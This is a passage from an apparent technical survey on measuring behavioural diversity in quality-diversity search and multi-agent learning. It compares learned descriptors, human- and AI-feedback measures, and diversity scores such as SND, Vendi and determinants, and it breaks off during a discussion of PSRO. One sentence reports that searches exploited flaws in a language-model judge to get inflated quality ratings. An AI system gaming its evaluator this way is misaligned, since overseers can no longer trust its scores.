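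Even the overall scale of the codes can shift, which makes a fixed threshold useless. AURORA therefore adjusts it towards a target archive size $N$:

$$d_{\min} \leftarrow d_{\min}\,\bigl(1 + K(|C| - N)\bigr) ,$$

where $|C|$ is the current number of agents and $K$ is a small constant. If the archive is too full, the threshold rises and fewer agents qualify.

Grillotti and Cully tested AURORA on a wheeled robot in a maze, a six-legged walker, and an arm that hits a puck. The records were colour pictures for the first two (12,288 numbers each) and 50 successive puck positions for the third. The learned code had ten numbers by default. They compared AURORA with the same algorithm using a hand-made measure, the final position of the robot or puck, and scored both by how much of a grid of final positions they covered. AURORA's coverage was close to that of the hand-made measure in all three tasks.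 The final position can always be worked out from the records they chose, which makes this result less surprising.

The stronger evidence for learned descriptors is that they can reveal variety the hand-made measure does not capture. With codes of more than two numbers, AURORA found six-legged robots with a wider range of body tilts, including some that rolled onto their backs. It also found more varied routes for the puck to reach the same place. However, the best solutions for each final puck position used more energy on average.

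In the maze, the pictures contain no information beyond the robot's final position. Yet with a two-number code, some robots that stopped close together had codes far apart. A new autoencoder, trained from scratch on the same archive, gave a more orderly map. The learned measures therefore depend partly on the order in which the search discovered behaviours, and two runs of one algorithm may give different results for which agents are similar.

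TAXONS, another method that trains an autoencoder during the search, selects agents for either novelty or surprise and ignores quality. Surprise is the error the autoencoder makes in reproducing an agent's record. In Grillotti and Cully's tests, TAXONS's coverage rose more slowly than AURORA's on all three tasks. Rewarding surprise is risky because it favours the agents whose records the autoencoder reproduces worst. When they had AURORA choose parents by surprise, its coverage on the six-legged robot fell after 5,000 iterations. They suspect that outliers filled the archive and made the autoencoder's training worse.

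Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis (2025) object in *Vector Quantized-Elites* that AURORA needs a lot of tuning and lacks a fixed grid. Their autoencoder learns a codebook, which is a list of typical codes. It replaces each new code with the nearest entry, and each entry serves as one cell of the archive. The method first runs random policies to get data for an initial codebook, then retrains at intervals. They report diverse, high-quality collections for robot arms and mobile robots. The designer still sets the number of entries, and full coverage means only that the archive has an agent for every entry. Behaviours absent from the training records may have no entry of their own.

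Compression also depends on how behaviour is recorded. The autoencoder's loss adds up squared errors, so unless someone rescales the data, recording a distance in centimetres instead of metres makes errors in it count 10,000 times as much. In images, a robot's body tends to count more than its foot because it covers more pixels. No encoder can recover what the record leaves out, so if the record contains only the two averages of foot contact, the short steps of runner E in the three-by-three example are lost.

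*AutoQD* replaces pictures with a more principled record, the distribution of states and actions that a policy visits. This is called its occupancy measure:

$$\rho^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, P(s_t = s,\, a_t = a \mid \pi) ,$$

where $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. If the agent can observe the full state, the occupancy measure determines the policy under standard assumptions, so in principle the record leaves nothing out. The method puts each visited state and action through a fixed set of random cosine functions and averages the results. The straight-line distance between two such averages approximates a standard distance between the distributions. A form of principal component analysis, which gives better agents more weight, then keeps the few directions in which the agents vary most.

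These few directions can still miss many behaviours. With a simulated two-legged walker, the learned measures overemphasised the foot joints, and the search missed gaits that lift the whole leg. Many of the half-cheetah agents moved forward by sliding, which was new but slow. The designer also chooses the width of the kernel, which sets how far apart two states must be to count as different.

### Learning from comparisons

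Neither kind of compression takes any account of what people would consider different. People may find it hard to define a measure, but they can often say that A is more like B than like C. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, train a network on such answers. The network gives each agent a code $z$, and for each answer the training reduces the loss

$$L = \max\bigl(0,\; \mu + D(z_A, z_B) - D(z_A, z_C)\bigr) ,$$

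where $D$ is the distance between two codes and $\mu$ is a margin. Suppose the margin is 1, and the network currently puts A at a distance of 2 from B and 1.5 from C. The loss is 1 + 2 − 1.5 = 1.5, so training moves A and B together and A and C apart. Once the distances are, for example, 1 and 2.5, the loss is zero and this answer has no further effect. After thousands of answers, the codes reproduce most of the judgements, and the search can use them as measures. Ding and colleagues collect new answers during the search, because the random agents at the start look nothing like the good ones found later.

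The answers don't determine what the axes mean, because rotating all the codes together leaves every distance unchanged. In the maze task, the network learned a rotated version of the floor plan.

In the two robot tasks, no person gave any answers. A program compared the agents' positions and answered accordingly, so the network was learning a measure that already existed. Ding and colleagues then scored each method on a grid of the true positions, from 0 to 100:

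| Task and measure | Every agent found | Final archive |
|---|---|---|
| Arm, true position | 74.8 | 74.8 |
| Arm, learned from comparisons | 72.5 | 56.4 |
| Arm, best version of AURORA | 53.0 | 18.3 |
| Maze, true position | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| Maze, learned from comparisons | 42.0 | 22.5 |
| Maze, best version of AURORA | 40.0 | 22.9 |

The measures learned from comparisons worked well for guiding the search but much less well for choosing which agents to keep. Their scores in the first column are almost as good as the true measure's, but that column includes agents that the search found and then discarded. The final archive is usually what a user receives, and in the maze it scored about half as much as the one built on true positions and no better than AURORA's.

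In *Diversity from Human Feedback*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2023) instead have the judge pick the most similar pair and the most different pair from each set of three runs. Their network takes the whole run as input, and training maximises the probability it assigns to the judge's answers. Again, the judge was a program, which compared how often each foot touched the ground. On new sets of three, the network got both pairs right 31% to 72% of the time, depending on the robot, while an autoencoder did so 17% to 37% of the time. Guessing would be right 17% of the time, because there are six possible answers. The autoencoder did no better than that on the half-cheetah, so its measure of similarity for that robot had almost nothing to do with foot contact.

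Higher accuracy did not always lead to a better archive. With the half-cheetah, the most accurate network (56%) led to a QD-score of about 850,000, while a simpler version (35%) reached almost 1.4 million. On average, searching with foot contact itself gave scores about two and a half times as high as searching with the main learned measure.

The experiments used 25,000 sets of three per robot. A person taking ten seconds per answer would need about 70 hours for each robot. People would also make mistakes and disagree with one another, which the program never did, and Wang and colleagues leave differences between judges to future work. The robot experiments show that comparisons can recover a measure someone could have written down, but they don't test whether people's answers would yield a better one.

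Ding and colleagues come closer to this with pictures from an image generator. They used a model trained on real human judgements of similarity both to guide the search and to score the result, so the improved score isn't surprising. More convincingly, 67% of answers in a blind study rated the new pictures as more diverse, while 25% favoured the ordinary output. Someone still has to decide what the judges see. They may notice a runner's step length in a video, but not if they're shown only where it stopped.

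### Asking a language model

In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023), the designer names the axes, and a language model, which can answer far more questions than a person, only places texts on them. In a search for opinions about eating vegetables, for example, a prompt asks the model whether a text is positive or negative, and the probabilities it gives to the two answers determine the text's position. Equal steps along this axis did not match equal changes in the text, so the researchers set the intervals by hand and made them narrower near the ends.

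People agreed with the model's labels about as often as they agreed with each other (83% and 80% of texts, averaged over this search and two searches for short stories), although these people were co-authors and selected colleagues. By the model's scores, the searches were significantly better than a fixed prompt with a few examples, but when people judged quality and variety, the two were almost level (0.772 against 0.767). There were also signs that the searches had exploited flaws in the model's judgement, so that some texts received higher quality ratings than they deserved.

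Naming an axis can make other aspects of a text worse. In a search for stories about a spy and a politician, one axis ran from a heroic spy to a heroic politician. Many of the results focused on the hero and neglected the interaction between the two characters, which most writers would care about.

### Pictures as measures, and the problem of distortion

A designer can also give examples of the variety they want instead of describing it. *Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces* does this with pictures. In one task, the objective is a photo of a hiker's face, and a set of landscape photos specifies the measure values to aim for. The search finds a hiker to suit each landscape, such as one in a thick jacket for the mountains. Nobody has to define a measure for "where the hiker is". But a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608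 numbers, and treating each one as a measure gives far more measures than ordinary algorithms can handle.

The main obstacle is distortion, where a large share of all possible solutions have nearly the same measure values. It occurs even with few measures. For example, if an arm of length 1 has 1,000 equal segments that each point in a random direction, its tip typically ends up only about $1/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.03$ from the base. Nearly all random arms therefore fall in a small patch in the middle of the space, which may be one reason MAP-Elites filled so little of the grid for the 1,000-joint arm. More measures make the problem worse because, with a fixed number of cells, each cell must be larger.

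Distortion can leave a search without any sense of direction. CMA-MAE, the method that Discount Model Search builds on, ranks each new solution by its improvement,

$$\Delta(\theta) = f(\theta) - f_A(m(\theta)) ,$$

where $f_A$ is a discount that grows in regions where the search has already found good solutions. CMA-MAE stores one discount per cell. If two equally good solutions fall in the same cell, they get the same improvement, even if one of them is right next to an unexplored region. In a test with ten measures and 10,000 cells, the method produced 540 solutions at a time, but eventually these fell in only about 30 different cells.

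Discount Model Search trains a neural network to predict the discount, so that it varies smoothly within a cell. The solution nearer the unexplored region then gets a lower discount and ranks higher. The method did better than CMA-MAE and similar algorithms on standard high-dimensional tests and on two tasks that use images as measures. It makes a large measure space easier to explore, but it doesn't determine what belongs there. If the set of landscapes contains no deserts, nothing directs the search towards a hiker dressed for one. How to compare images is also a choice, and Grillotti and Cully warn that the straight-line distance between two images is often not relevant.

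### Learning where to search

Bendib and colleagues use behavioural foundation models to change what the search varies, but their measures are still hand-made. Such a model learns from a large set of recorded behaviour, without rewards, to turn a short code into a working policy. The search then varies the 50 numbers in this code instead of the roughly 20,000 parameters of an ordinary policy network.

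Searching the codes helped most on hard tasks. It worked well when a simulated ant had to cross a maze or an arm had to move a cube, while every method that searched the parameters directly had a QD-score near zero. In every environment, even 10,000 random codes covered more of the grid than 10,000 random networks.

However, the choice of which behaviour to record limits the differences the search can find, even before anyone chooses a measure. The model stays fixed during the search, so the search cannot reach behaviours the model cannot produce. Records of random exploration produced better models than records of experts, because they covered more kinds of behaviour. They also produced better models than records from an earlier quality-diversity search, which had concentrated on refining agents it already had.

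### Has the designer's bias gone?

Learning descriptors removes one kind of bias, since AURORA could find a robot on its back without anyone having thought of that behaviour first. But someone still chose the camera, the loss, the judge or the set of pictures, and these choices are harder to inspect than a measure called "share of time on the front foot", which a user can object to after reading its name. With an autoencoder, the user has to work out what the third number represents before objecting to it.

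Researchers usually test learned measures by scoring them on a hand-made grid, which makes the bias harder to see. A good score shows that the search also produced the variety an expert had in mind. Other kinds of variety don't raise the score, so a learned measure that led to better variety could look like a failure.

The results can still be informative. On all six tasks in *AutoQD*, searching with the learned measures gave a higher QD-score on the hand-made grid than searching with the hand-made measures. For a four-legged robot, the score was about 3.6 million with the learned measures and 1.8 million with the hand-made ones. The mazes and the robot-arm tasks showed the same reversal, but the *AutoQD* result rests on only three runs per method. Scoring with a learned measure has the opposite problem. The Vendi scores in *AutoQD* use the same kind of code as the method itself, with a fresh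 set of random functions, so they favour the differences the method was built to find.

One experiment in the paper avoids both kinds of measure by testing whether a population contains an agent that copes with a change. The experimenters varied the friction or the mass of a two-legged walker and recorded how well the best agent did across the range:

| Method | Vendi score | Changed friction | Changed mass |
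|---|---|---|---|
| AutoQD | 12.2 | 1,430 | 296 |
| AURORA | 2.9 | 1,309 | 261 |
| Hand-made measures | 1.6 | 30 | 13 |
| DvD-ES | 1.1 | 1,204 | 114 |

The learned measures clearly beat the hand-made ones here. But DvD-ES, which trains a population for reward and diversity together, ended with effectively a single behaviour and still did nearly as well as AURORA when the friction changed. A good agent can cope with a change even if the population has no variety, so the friction results are weak evidence that the learned measures found useful differences. The mass results are somewhat better evidence, because DvD-ES did less than half as well there as either population with learned measures.

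## How are differences between agents combined into one score?

Each Vendi score in the walker experiment reduces a whole population to one number. Most such scores need a measure of distance between two agents and a rule for combining those distances across the population.

### The distance between two policies

For any observation, a policy gives each possible action a probability. One can therefore show two agents the same observation and compare the resulting distributions, $p$ and $q$. The simplest comparison is the total variation distance:

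$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a |p(a) - q(a)| .$$

If one agent turns left 90% of the time and another 60%, and both otherwise turn right, the distance between them is 0.3. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) averages this distance over pairs of agents and interprets the result as the chance that two agents would act differently in the same state. This interpretation is exact only for agents that never randomise. Two agents that each turn left or right at random with equal probability act differently half the time, but the distance between them is zero.

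The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence instead averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)} .$$

It is infinite if the first agent sometimes takes an action that the second never takes, and swapping the agents can change its value.

The Wasserstein distance treats probability as a pile of sand, and measures the least effort needed to move one pile into the shape of the other. It therefore takes account of how far apart the actions are. Robot policies often output a normal distribution for each action, with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. For two of these, the version called $W_2$ has a simple formula:

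$$W_2(p,q) = \sqrt{(\mu_p - \mu_q)^2 + (\sigma_p - \sigma_q)^2} .$$

If the standard deviations are equal, $W_2$ is just the gap between the means, while the KL divergence is $(\mu_p - \mu_q)^2 / 2\sigma^2$. This matters because trained policies often become nearly deterministic, so $\sigma$ approaches zero. Suppose that two agents steer with means 0.1 apart:

| Standard deviation of both | KL divergence | Total variation | Wasserstein |
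|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 1.00 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 5,000 | 1.00 | 0.1 |

The agents' steering hardly changes between the last two rows, but the KL divergence rises a hundredfold. Total variation, by contrast, has already reached its maximum, so it can't distinguish this pair from two agents that steer in opposite directions.

Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023) chose the Wasserstein distance for this reason in *System Neural Diversity*. It also satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance between two agents is at most the sum of their distances to a third. The KL divergence does not satisfy this inequality, even in its symmetric form. However, the Wasserstein distance depends on the units used to measure actions. If an action combines steering and speed, someone has to decide what difference in speed counts as much as a given difference in steering.

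### Which observations count

Two agents may act alike in one situation and differently in another, so the distance between them is an average over a set of observations $B$:

$$d(i,j) = \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{o \in B} W_2\bigl(\pi_i(o), \pi_j(o)\bigr) .$$

The choice of $B$ can change the result a lot. Suppose two agents drive identically along corridors, but at a junction one steers fully left (−1) and the other fully right (1). The distance is 0.1 if 5% of the observations come from the junction, and 1 if half do.

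Bettini and colleagues run the team several times and use everything its members observe, to avoid observations the agents never met in training, where a policy's output may be arbitrary. For the same reason, they criticise the method in *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning* (Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2020), which samples states at random. Parker-Holder and colleagues tried other ways to pick the states and found that their method was not very sensitive to the choice.

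Pooling the team's observations doesn't fully solve the problem either. In a football team, the score would compare the goalkeeper and a defender partly on what the striker sees, which they may never have encountered in training. Replacing the striker can also change the measured distance between the other two. In *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024) pool observations from the training data in the same way and smooth the resulting score from one batch to the next.

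### The mean distance and its preference for clones

The rules for combining distances are easiest to compare on a small example. Suppose there is only one observation, and each of four agents always steers by a fixed amount between 0 and 1. The distance between two agents is the difference between their steering amounts. One population has two pairs of clones, at 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the other is spread evenly, at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, use these positions to criticise a score based on the shortest round trip through all the agents, which has length 2 in both populations. If the range from 0 to 1 is divided into four equal cells, coverage, the number of cells containing at least one agent, is two for the pairs and four for the even spread.

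System Neural Diversity (SND) is the mean distance over all pairs of agents:

$$\mathrm{SND} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} d(i,j) .$$

The two pairs of clones have four distances of 1 and two of 0, so their mean distance is 0.67. The even spread has three distances of 1/3, two of 2/3 and one of 1, so its mean is 0.56, which makes the clones more diverse by this score.

This is because moving the agent at 1/3 down to 0 takes it further from the two agents above it and closer to only one, so the total distance rises. Moving agents towards the edges can also raise the mean distance in larger populations. For 16 points in a unit square, Mironov and Prokhorenkova report that the highest possible mean distance is 0.91, reached with four points at each corner. Points spread evenly over the square have a mean distance of 0.71.

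In *A Measure of Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems*, Twu, Mostofi and Egerstedt object to the mean squared distance, which biologists call Rao's quadratic entropy, for the same reason. They multiply it by the population's entropy, which measures how evenly the agents are divided among types. If each position in the example counts as a type, the pairs score 0.50 and the even spread 0.56, which reverses their order.

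SND does penalise clones in one sense. If $n$ agents form $c$ equal groups of clones, all a distance $x$ apart, it equals

$$x \, \frac{n(c-1)}{c(n-1)} .$$

Two agents at 0 and 1 have a score of 1. Cloning both gives 0.67, and cloning all four gives 0.57. The score falls towards 0.5 as the clones multiply, but it can still be higher than the score of a population with no clones.

### Entropy at every scale

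Balch (2000), in *Hierarchic Social Entropy*, starts from the idea that diversity depends on how many groups of similar agents there are and what share of the agents is in each. If $p_i$ is the share in group $i$, Shannon's entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

Four agents in one group have an entropy of 0 bits. A split of three and one gives 0.81, two and two gives 1, and four separate groups give 2. This ignores how far apart the groups are, so an agent that has only just left a group counts as much as one at the far end of the space. Balch therefore groups the agents at every level $h$, where a higher level allows less similar agents into the same group, and adds up the entropies:

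$$\mathrm{HSE} = \int_0^\infty H(h)\, dh .$$

The two pairs of clones form two groups at every level $h$ below 1 and a single group above it, so their hierarchic social entropy (HSE) is 1. For the even spread, the HSE depends on the grouping rule. Below $h = 1/3$ there are four groups, with an entropy of 2 bits. If any two agents within $h$ of each other must share a group, all four join a single group at $h = 1/3$, because each is within $h$ of its neighbour, and the HSE is only 0.67. Balch's definition instead allows groups to overlap and requires every two members of a group to be within $h$ of each other. The agents then form three overlapping pairs from $h = 1/3$ to $h = 2/3$ and two overlapping triples from $h = 2/3$ to $h = 1$, and the HSE is 1.53. The clones therefore score higher than the even spread under the first rule but lower under the second, so an HSE is hard to interpret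 without knowing the grouping rule.

### The determinant of a similarity matrix

Parker-Holder and colleagues represent each agent by the list of actions it takes in a set of states, $\phi_i$. They convert distances between these lists into similarities,

$$K_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert \phi_i - \phi_j \rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right) ,$$

and use the determinant of the matrix, $\det K$, as the diversity of the population. A similarity of 1 means that two agents act identically, and the length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. One can picture each agent as an edge of a box. The determinant grows with the volume of the box, and two clones share an edge, which makes the box flat.

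The two pairs of clones therefore score exactly 0 at any length scale. The even spread scores 0.18 if $\ell = 1/3$ but 0.000013 if $\ell = 1$, so readers need to know $\ell$ to interpret the size of a determinant.

A small problem in the paper shows what the determinant captures that the mean distance misses. An agent makes two choices in a row, each left (−1), down (0) or right (1). Five combinations earn the full reward: the four that use only left and right, and down twice. If five agents all earn the full reward, the determinant is positive only when each has found a different combination. But the mean distance would be higher if the agent that goes down became a copy of another, because its distances to the other four would add up to 6.83 instead of 5.66.

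However, a single pair of clones makes the determinant zero no matter how varied the other agents are, so it cannot rank two populations that both contain clones. This matters less for a training objective, which only has to push agents apart, than for a published score.

### An effective number of agents

*The Vendi Score* (2022) uses the same kind of matrix less strictly. It divides $K$ by the number of agents $n$, finds the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the result, which add up to 1, and takes the exponential of their entropy:

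$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right) .$$

A score of 3 means that the population is as diverse as three completely dissimilar agents.

The simplest kernel, or similarity function, is an exact match, which gives 1 for identical agents and 0 for all others. The eigenvalues for the two pairs of clones are then 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0, so the score is 2. For the even spread, all four eigenvalues are 1/4, so the score is 4. But agents at 0, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 would also score 4, so an exact match is a poor choice when behaviour varies continuously.

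With the smoother kernel used for the determinant and $\ell = 1/3$, the Vendi score is 2.00 for the clones and 2.94 for the even spread. With $\ell = 1$, it is 1.64 for the clones and 1.47 for the even spread. When $\ell$ is this large, all the agents count as fairly similar, and the score mostly reflects how far they are from their average, which is greatest when they crowd at the two ends. The Vendi score can therefore rank the clones above the even spread, as the mean distance does, depending on the choice of $\ell$, which is easy to overlook.

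The score also depends on how evenly agents are spread across behaviours. If only identical behaviours count as similar, four agents at 0, 0, 0 and 1 score 1.75, while an even split would score 2. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds an adjustable order to the score, which determines how much rare behaviours count. For these four agents, the score is 2 at order zero, which counts both behaviours fully, and 1.33 at order infinity, where only the most common behaviour matters.

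### Outer limits and empty regions

Two other scores use the agents' positions in the measure space directly. The convex hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the agents, and its volume is

$$V = \mathrm{Vol}\Bigl\{\textstyle\sum_i w_i x_i \;:\; w_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i w_i = 1\Bigr\} ,$$

where $x_i$ is the position of agent $i$. On a line, this is the distance from the lowest agent to the highest, so both populations score 1. *Persona Generators* (2026), which creates varied simulated people, warns that a few extreme outliers can maximise the hull while its interior stays empty. The hull also has no volume if there are too few agents. Four agents can enclose a volume in three dimensions but not in four.

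Dispersion, as *Persona Generators* defines it, is the radius of the largest empty ball. In other words, it is the distance from the most neglected point of the space $S$ to the nearest agent:

$$\max_{z \in S} \, \min_i \lVert z - x_i \rVert .$$

Lower values are better. With the clones, the point at 1/2 is 0.50 away from the nearest agent, while with the even spread, no point is more than 0.17 away from the nearest agent. The paper estimates the value from 10,000 random points.

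This score depends heavily on where the space ends. If the axis ran from 0 to 3, both populations would have a dispersion of 2, because no agent is near 3. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) uses "dispersion" differently, to mean the smallest distance between any two members, so higher values are better. By that definition, the clones score 0 and the even spread scores 1/3.

| Score | Two pairs of clones | Even spread | More diverse |
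|---|---|---|---|
| SND | 0.67 | 0.56 | clones |
| HSE, chained groups | 1.00 | 0.67 | clones |
| HSE, overlapping groups | 1.00 | 1.53 | even spread |
| Determinant, $\ell = 1/3$ | 0 | 0.18 | even spread |
| Vendi, exact match | 2 | 4 | even spread |
| Vendi, $\ell = 1/3$ | 2.00 | 2.94 | even spread |
| Vendi, $\ell = 1$ | 1.64 | 1.47 | clones |
| Convex hull | 1 | 1 | tie |
| Dispersion (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.17 | even spread |
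| Coverage of four cells | 2 | 4 | even spread |

Kent, Branke and colleagues (2022), in *A Discretization-Free Metric For Assessing Quality Diversity Algorithms*, avoid cells in another way, with a measure that also accounts for quality. They pick many target behaviours at random and check how good the population's agents are near each one, with varying tolerance for distance from the target.

### Team size and redundancy

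Researchers disagree about what a score should do when the number of agents changes. Suppose two agents are a distance $x$ apart, and a third joins at distance $x$ from both. SND stays at $x$. Bettini and colleagues want this so that they can compare teams of different sizes, though they accept that it may not suit every purpose. HSE rises from $x$ to $1.58x$, and the Vendi score rises too. The determinant falls, for example from 0.75 to 0.50 if every pair of agents has a similarity of 0.5. Someone collecting training partners would probably want the score to rise when the third agent joins.

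Scores that grow with the number of agents can still be compared fairly if the samples are the same size. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) compares sets of opinions from language models by mean distance, number of clusters and Vendi score. For the last two, Yao repeatedly draws random subsets the size of the smallest set and averages the results, a method ecologists call rarefaction.

There is a similar disagreement about whether adding clones should change the score. Bettini and colleagues want redundancy to lower it, and they criticise HSE because it stays the same when every agent gets a clone. The Vendi score also stays the same. *Selecting a Maximum Solow-Polasky Diversity Subset in General Metric Spaces Is NP-hard* (2026) describes an older set of requirements from biologists that asks for nearly the opposite. It includes twinning, the requirement that adding an identical species should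 not change the score. Either answer can be reasonable, because a second identical goalkeeper adds nothing to a team's repertoire but makes the average pair of players more alike.

### Three axioms

Mironov and Prokhorenkova set team size aside and ask what a score should do with a fixed number of agents. They propose three axioms:

- **Monotonicity:** if some distances grow and none shrink, the score must rise.
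- **Uniqueness:** replacing a clone with an agent unlike any of the others must raise the score.
- **Continuity:** small changes in the distances must cause only small changes in the score.

In the four-agent example, the uniqueness axiom alone implies that the even spread scores higher than 0, 0, 1, 1. Replacing one of the clones at 0 with an agent at 1/3 must raise the score, and then replacing one of the clones at 1 with an agent at 2/3 must raise it again.

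None of the 14 existing measures that Mironov and Prokhorenkova examined satisfies all three axioms. The table gives their results for the mean distance, the determinant and the Vendi score. The rows for HSE and the convex hull show the results of the same tests.

| Score | Monotonicity | Uniqueness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance (SND) | yes | no | yes |
| Determinant | no | no | yes |
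| Vendi, smooth kernel | no | no | yes |
| HSE, chained groups | no | no | yes |
| Convex hull | no | no | yes |

Dispersion is not in the table because it depends on the surrounding space as well as on the distances between agents.

Moving agents apart can lower a diversity score. If three agents form a triangle with two sides of length 1, the triangle flattens into a line as the third side approaches 2, and the area of its convex hull shrinks to zero. Scores based on similarity matrices can also fall. In *Geometric Kernel Diversity*, Ban, Roh and colleagues (2026) lengthened the third side from 1.76 to 1.99, and the determinant fell from 0.375 to 0.347 and the Vendi score from 2.294 to 2.288.

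Ban and colleagues also tested how often the scores break the axioms, using 5,000 sets of ten images that a neural network had turned into points. They first tested monotonicity by stretching one distance in each set as far as possible without changing the others, typically by 39%. This should not lower the score, but the determinant fell in 88% of cases and the Vendi score in 34%. The Vendi score's drops were all smaller than 1%. They then replaced one image with a copy of another, which should lower the score. The mean distance rose in 19% of cases, the Vendi score in 2%, and the determinant in none.

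### Scores that satisfy the axioms

Mironov and Prokhorenkova constructed two scores that satisfy all three axioms. One is a sum over group sizes, from two agents up to the whole population. Each size contributes the largest product of pairwise distances found in any group of that size. The two pairs of clones score 1, because any group of three or more agents includes two clones, which makes its product zero. The even spread scores 1.24. Both constructed scores are NP-hard to compute, so the time needed is likely to grow extremely fast with the number of agents. They left open whether a practical score could satisfy the axioms.

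Ban and colleagues solved part of the problem in October 2026. They put a smooth bump of volume 1 over each agent and measure the total volume the bumps cover, counting overlaps once. Clones have the same bump, so they add nothing. For agents on a line, with gaps $\Delta_i$ between neighbours and bumps of width $\sigma$, the score is

$$1 + \sum_i \frac{\Delta_i}{\sqrt{\Delta_i^2 + 4\sigma^2}} .$$

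With $\sigma = 1/3$, the clones score 1.83 and the even spread 2.34. With $\sigma = 1$, the scores are 1.45 and 1.49. The width $\sigma$ affects the gap between the scores but can never reverse their order, as it can with the Vendi score. A fast randomised method approximates the score in any number of dimensions.

The guarantee requires that the distances could be straight-line distances between points in ordinary space, which is not always true of distances between policies. For example, suppose that four agents cover all the ways to choose 0 or 1 in two situations, and that the distance between two agents is the fraction of situations in which they choose differently. The agents that choose (0, 0) and (1, 1) are 1 apart, and the agents that choose (0, 1) and (1, 0) are each 0.5 away from both. In ordinary space, (0, 1) and (1, 0) would therefore both have to be at the midpoint between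 (0, 0) and (1, 1), but they are 1 apart. Parker-Holder and colleagues avoid this problem by using each agent's list of actions as its coordinates.

The axioms are open to objection. Mironov and Prokhorenkova prove that if a score satisfies uniqueness and continuity, it cannot depend on which agents have clones, so agents at 0, 0, 0, 1 must score the same as agents at 0, 0, 1, 1. Balch requires an even split between groups to score higher than an uneven one, so no score can satisfy both axioms and Balch's requirement. Ignoring extra copies seems right for a repertoire of skills, but not for agents that vote on an answer, since three copies against one is a majority and two against two is a tie.

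Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested scores by experiment instead. They built sets of 10,000 items that differed only in the number of categories, how evenly the items were divided among them, or how different the categories were. They checked whether each of 21 scores put the sets in the right order. Six scores did well in all three respects on artificial data, but none did on sentences from Wikipedia. The average correlation with the correct order was 0.88 for the best score, Graph Entropy, and 0.77 for the Vendi score, while the convex hull did worst overall. Su and colleagues advise against using the mean distance, although its results on the sentences varied with the model that turned the sentences into points. Their items were not agents, and their sets were much larger than many teams of agents, which have only a handful of members.

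## Should agents be compared by their actions, their payoffs or the responses they call for?

Total variation, the KL divergence and the Wasserstein distance all compare agents by their actions. When agents play with or against others, there are two alternatives. One is to compare their payoffs, which are the scores they get with a set of partners or opponents $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$. An agent's payoff vector lists these scores:

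$$m(\pi) = \bigl(u(\pi,\pi_1), \dots, u(\pi,\pi_n)\bigr) .$$

The other is to compare their best responses, the policies that score highest with or against each of them.

Suppose that robots have to get past each other in a corridor, and that a pair scores more the sooner both are through. The three comparisons can disagree in several ways:

| Two robots to compare | Actions | Payoffs | Best responses |
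|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep left, but one also flashes a light that nobody reacts to | different | same | same |
| Both keep left, but one drives at half speed | different | different | same |
| Both keep left, but one swerves right at the last moment | nearly the same | very different | different |
| One keeps left and one keeps right, and every test partner stops and waits in an alcove | different | same | different |

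Comparing actions gives the finest distinctions, because two agents that act alike in every situation must earn the same payoffs and call for the same best responses. Payoffs depend on which partners are in the test. In the last row, adding one partner that kept left would have revealed the difference.

### Exploitability and PSRO

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. Such games often contain cycles, as rock-paper-scissors does, so an agent that always plays the same way is easy to beat. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, use exploitability to measure how far a pair of policies is from an equilibrium:

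$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_1,\pi_2) = \frac{1}{2}\Bigl[\max_{a} u(a,\pi_2) - \min_{b} u(\pi_1,b)\Bigr] ,$$

where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the two players' policies, $u$ is the first player's payoff, and $a$ and $b$ are the policies they could switch to. This is the average amount a player could gain by switching to a best response. If both players always choose rock, each could gain 1 by switching to paper, so the exploitability is 1. If both choose at random with equal probabilities, it is 0.

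Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is an algorithm that approaches an equilibrium by growing a population for each player:

1. Play every agent in one population against every agent in the other, and record the average payoffs in a table.
2. Find a Nash equilibrium of the small game in which each player only chooses which of its agents to use. This gives a mixture of agents for each player.
3. Train an approximate best response to the opponent's mixture.
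4. Add it to the population and go back to step 1.

If PSRO starts with rock alone, it adds paper, which beats rock, and then scissors, which beats paper. The equilibrium of the small game is then an even mixture of all three, as it is in the full game.

With exact best responses, PSRO eventually reaches an equilibrium of any finite game, but it can be very slow. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that for any rule that picks the mixture in step 2 from the payoff table alone, there is a game in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every strategy first. In experiments in *NashPG* (2025), PSRO often converged more slowly than a method that refines one policy instead of growing a population. Many variants of PSRO therefore reward a new agent for being different from the existing ones as well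 as for winning.

### Three measures of payoff diversity

Earlier variants mostly measured difference by payoffs. Let $M$ be the payoff table, with one row for each of the player's agents, so that each row is a payoff vector. Effective diversity adds up the wins among the agents that the equilibrium uses:

$$\sigma^{\top} \lfloor M \rfloor_+ \, \sigma' ,$$

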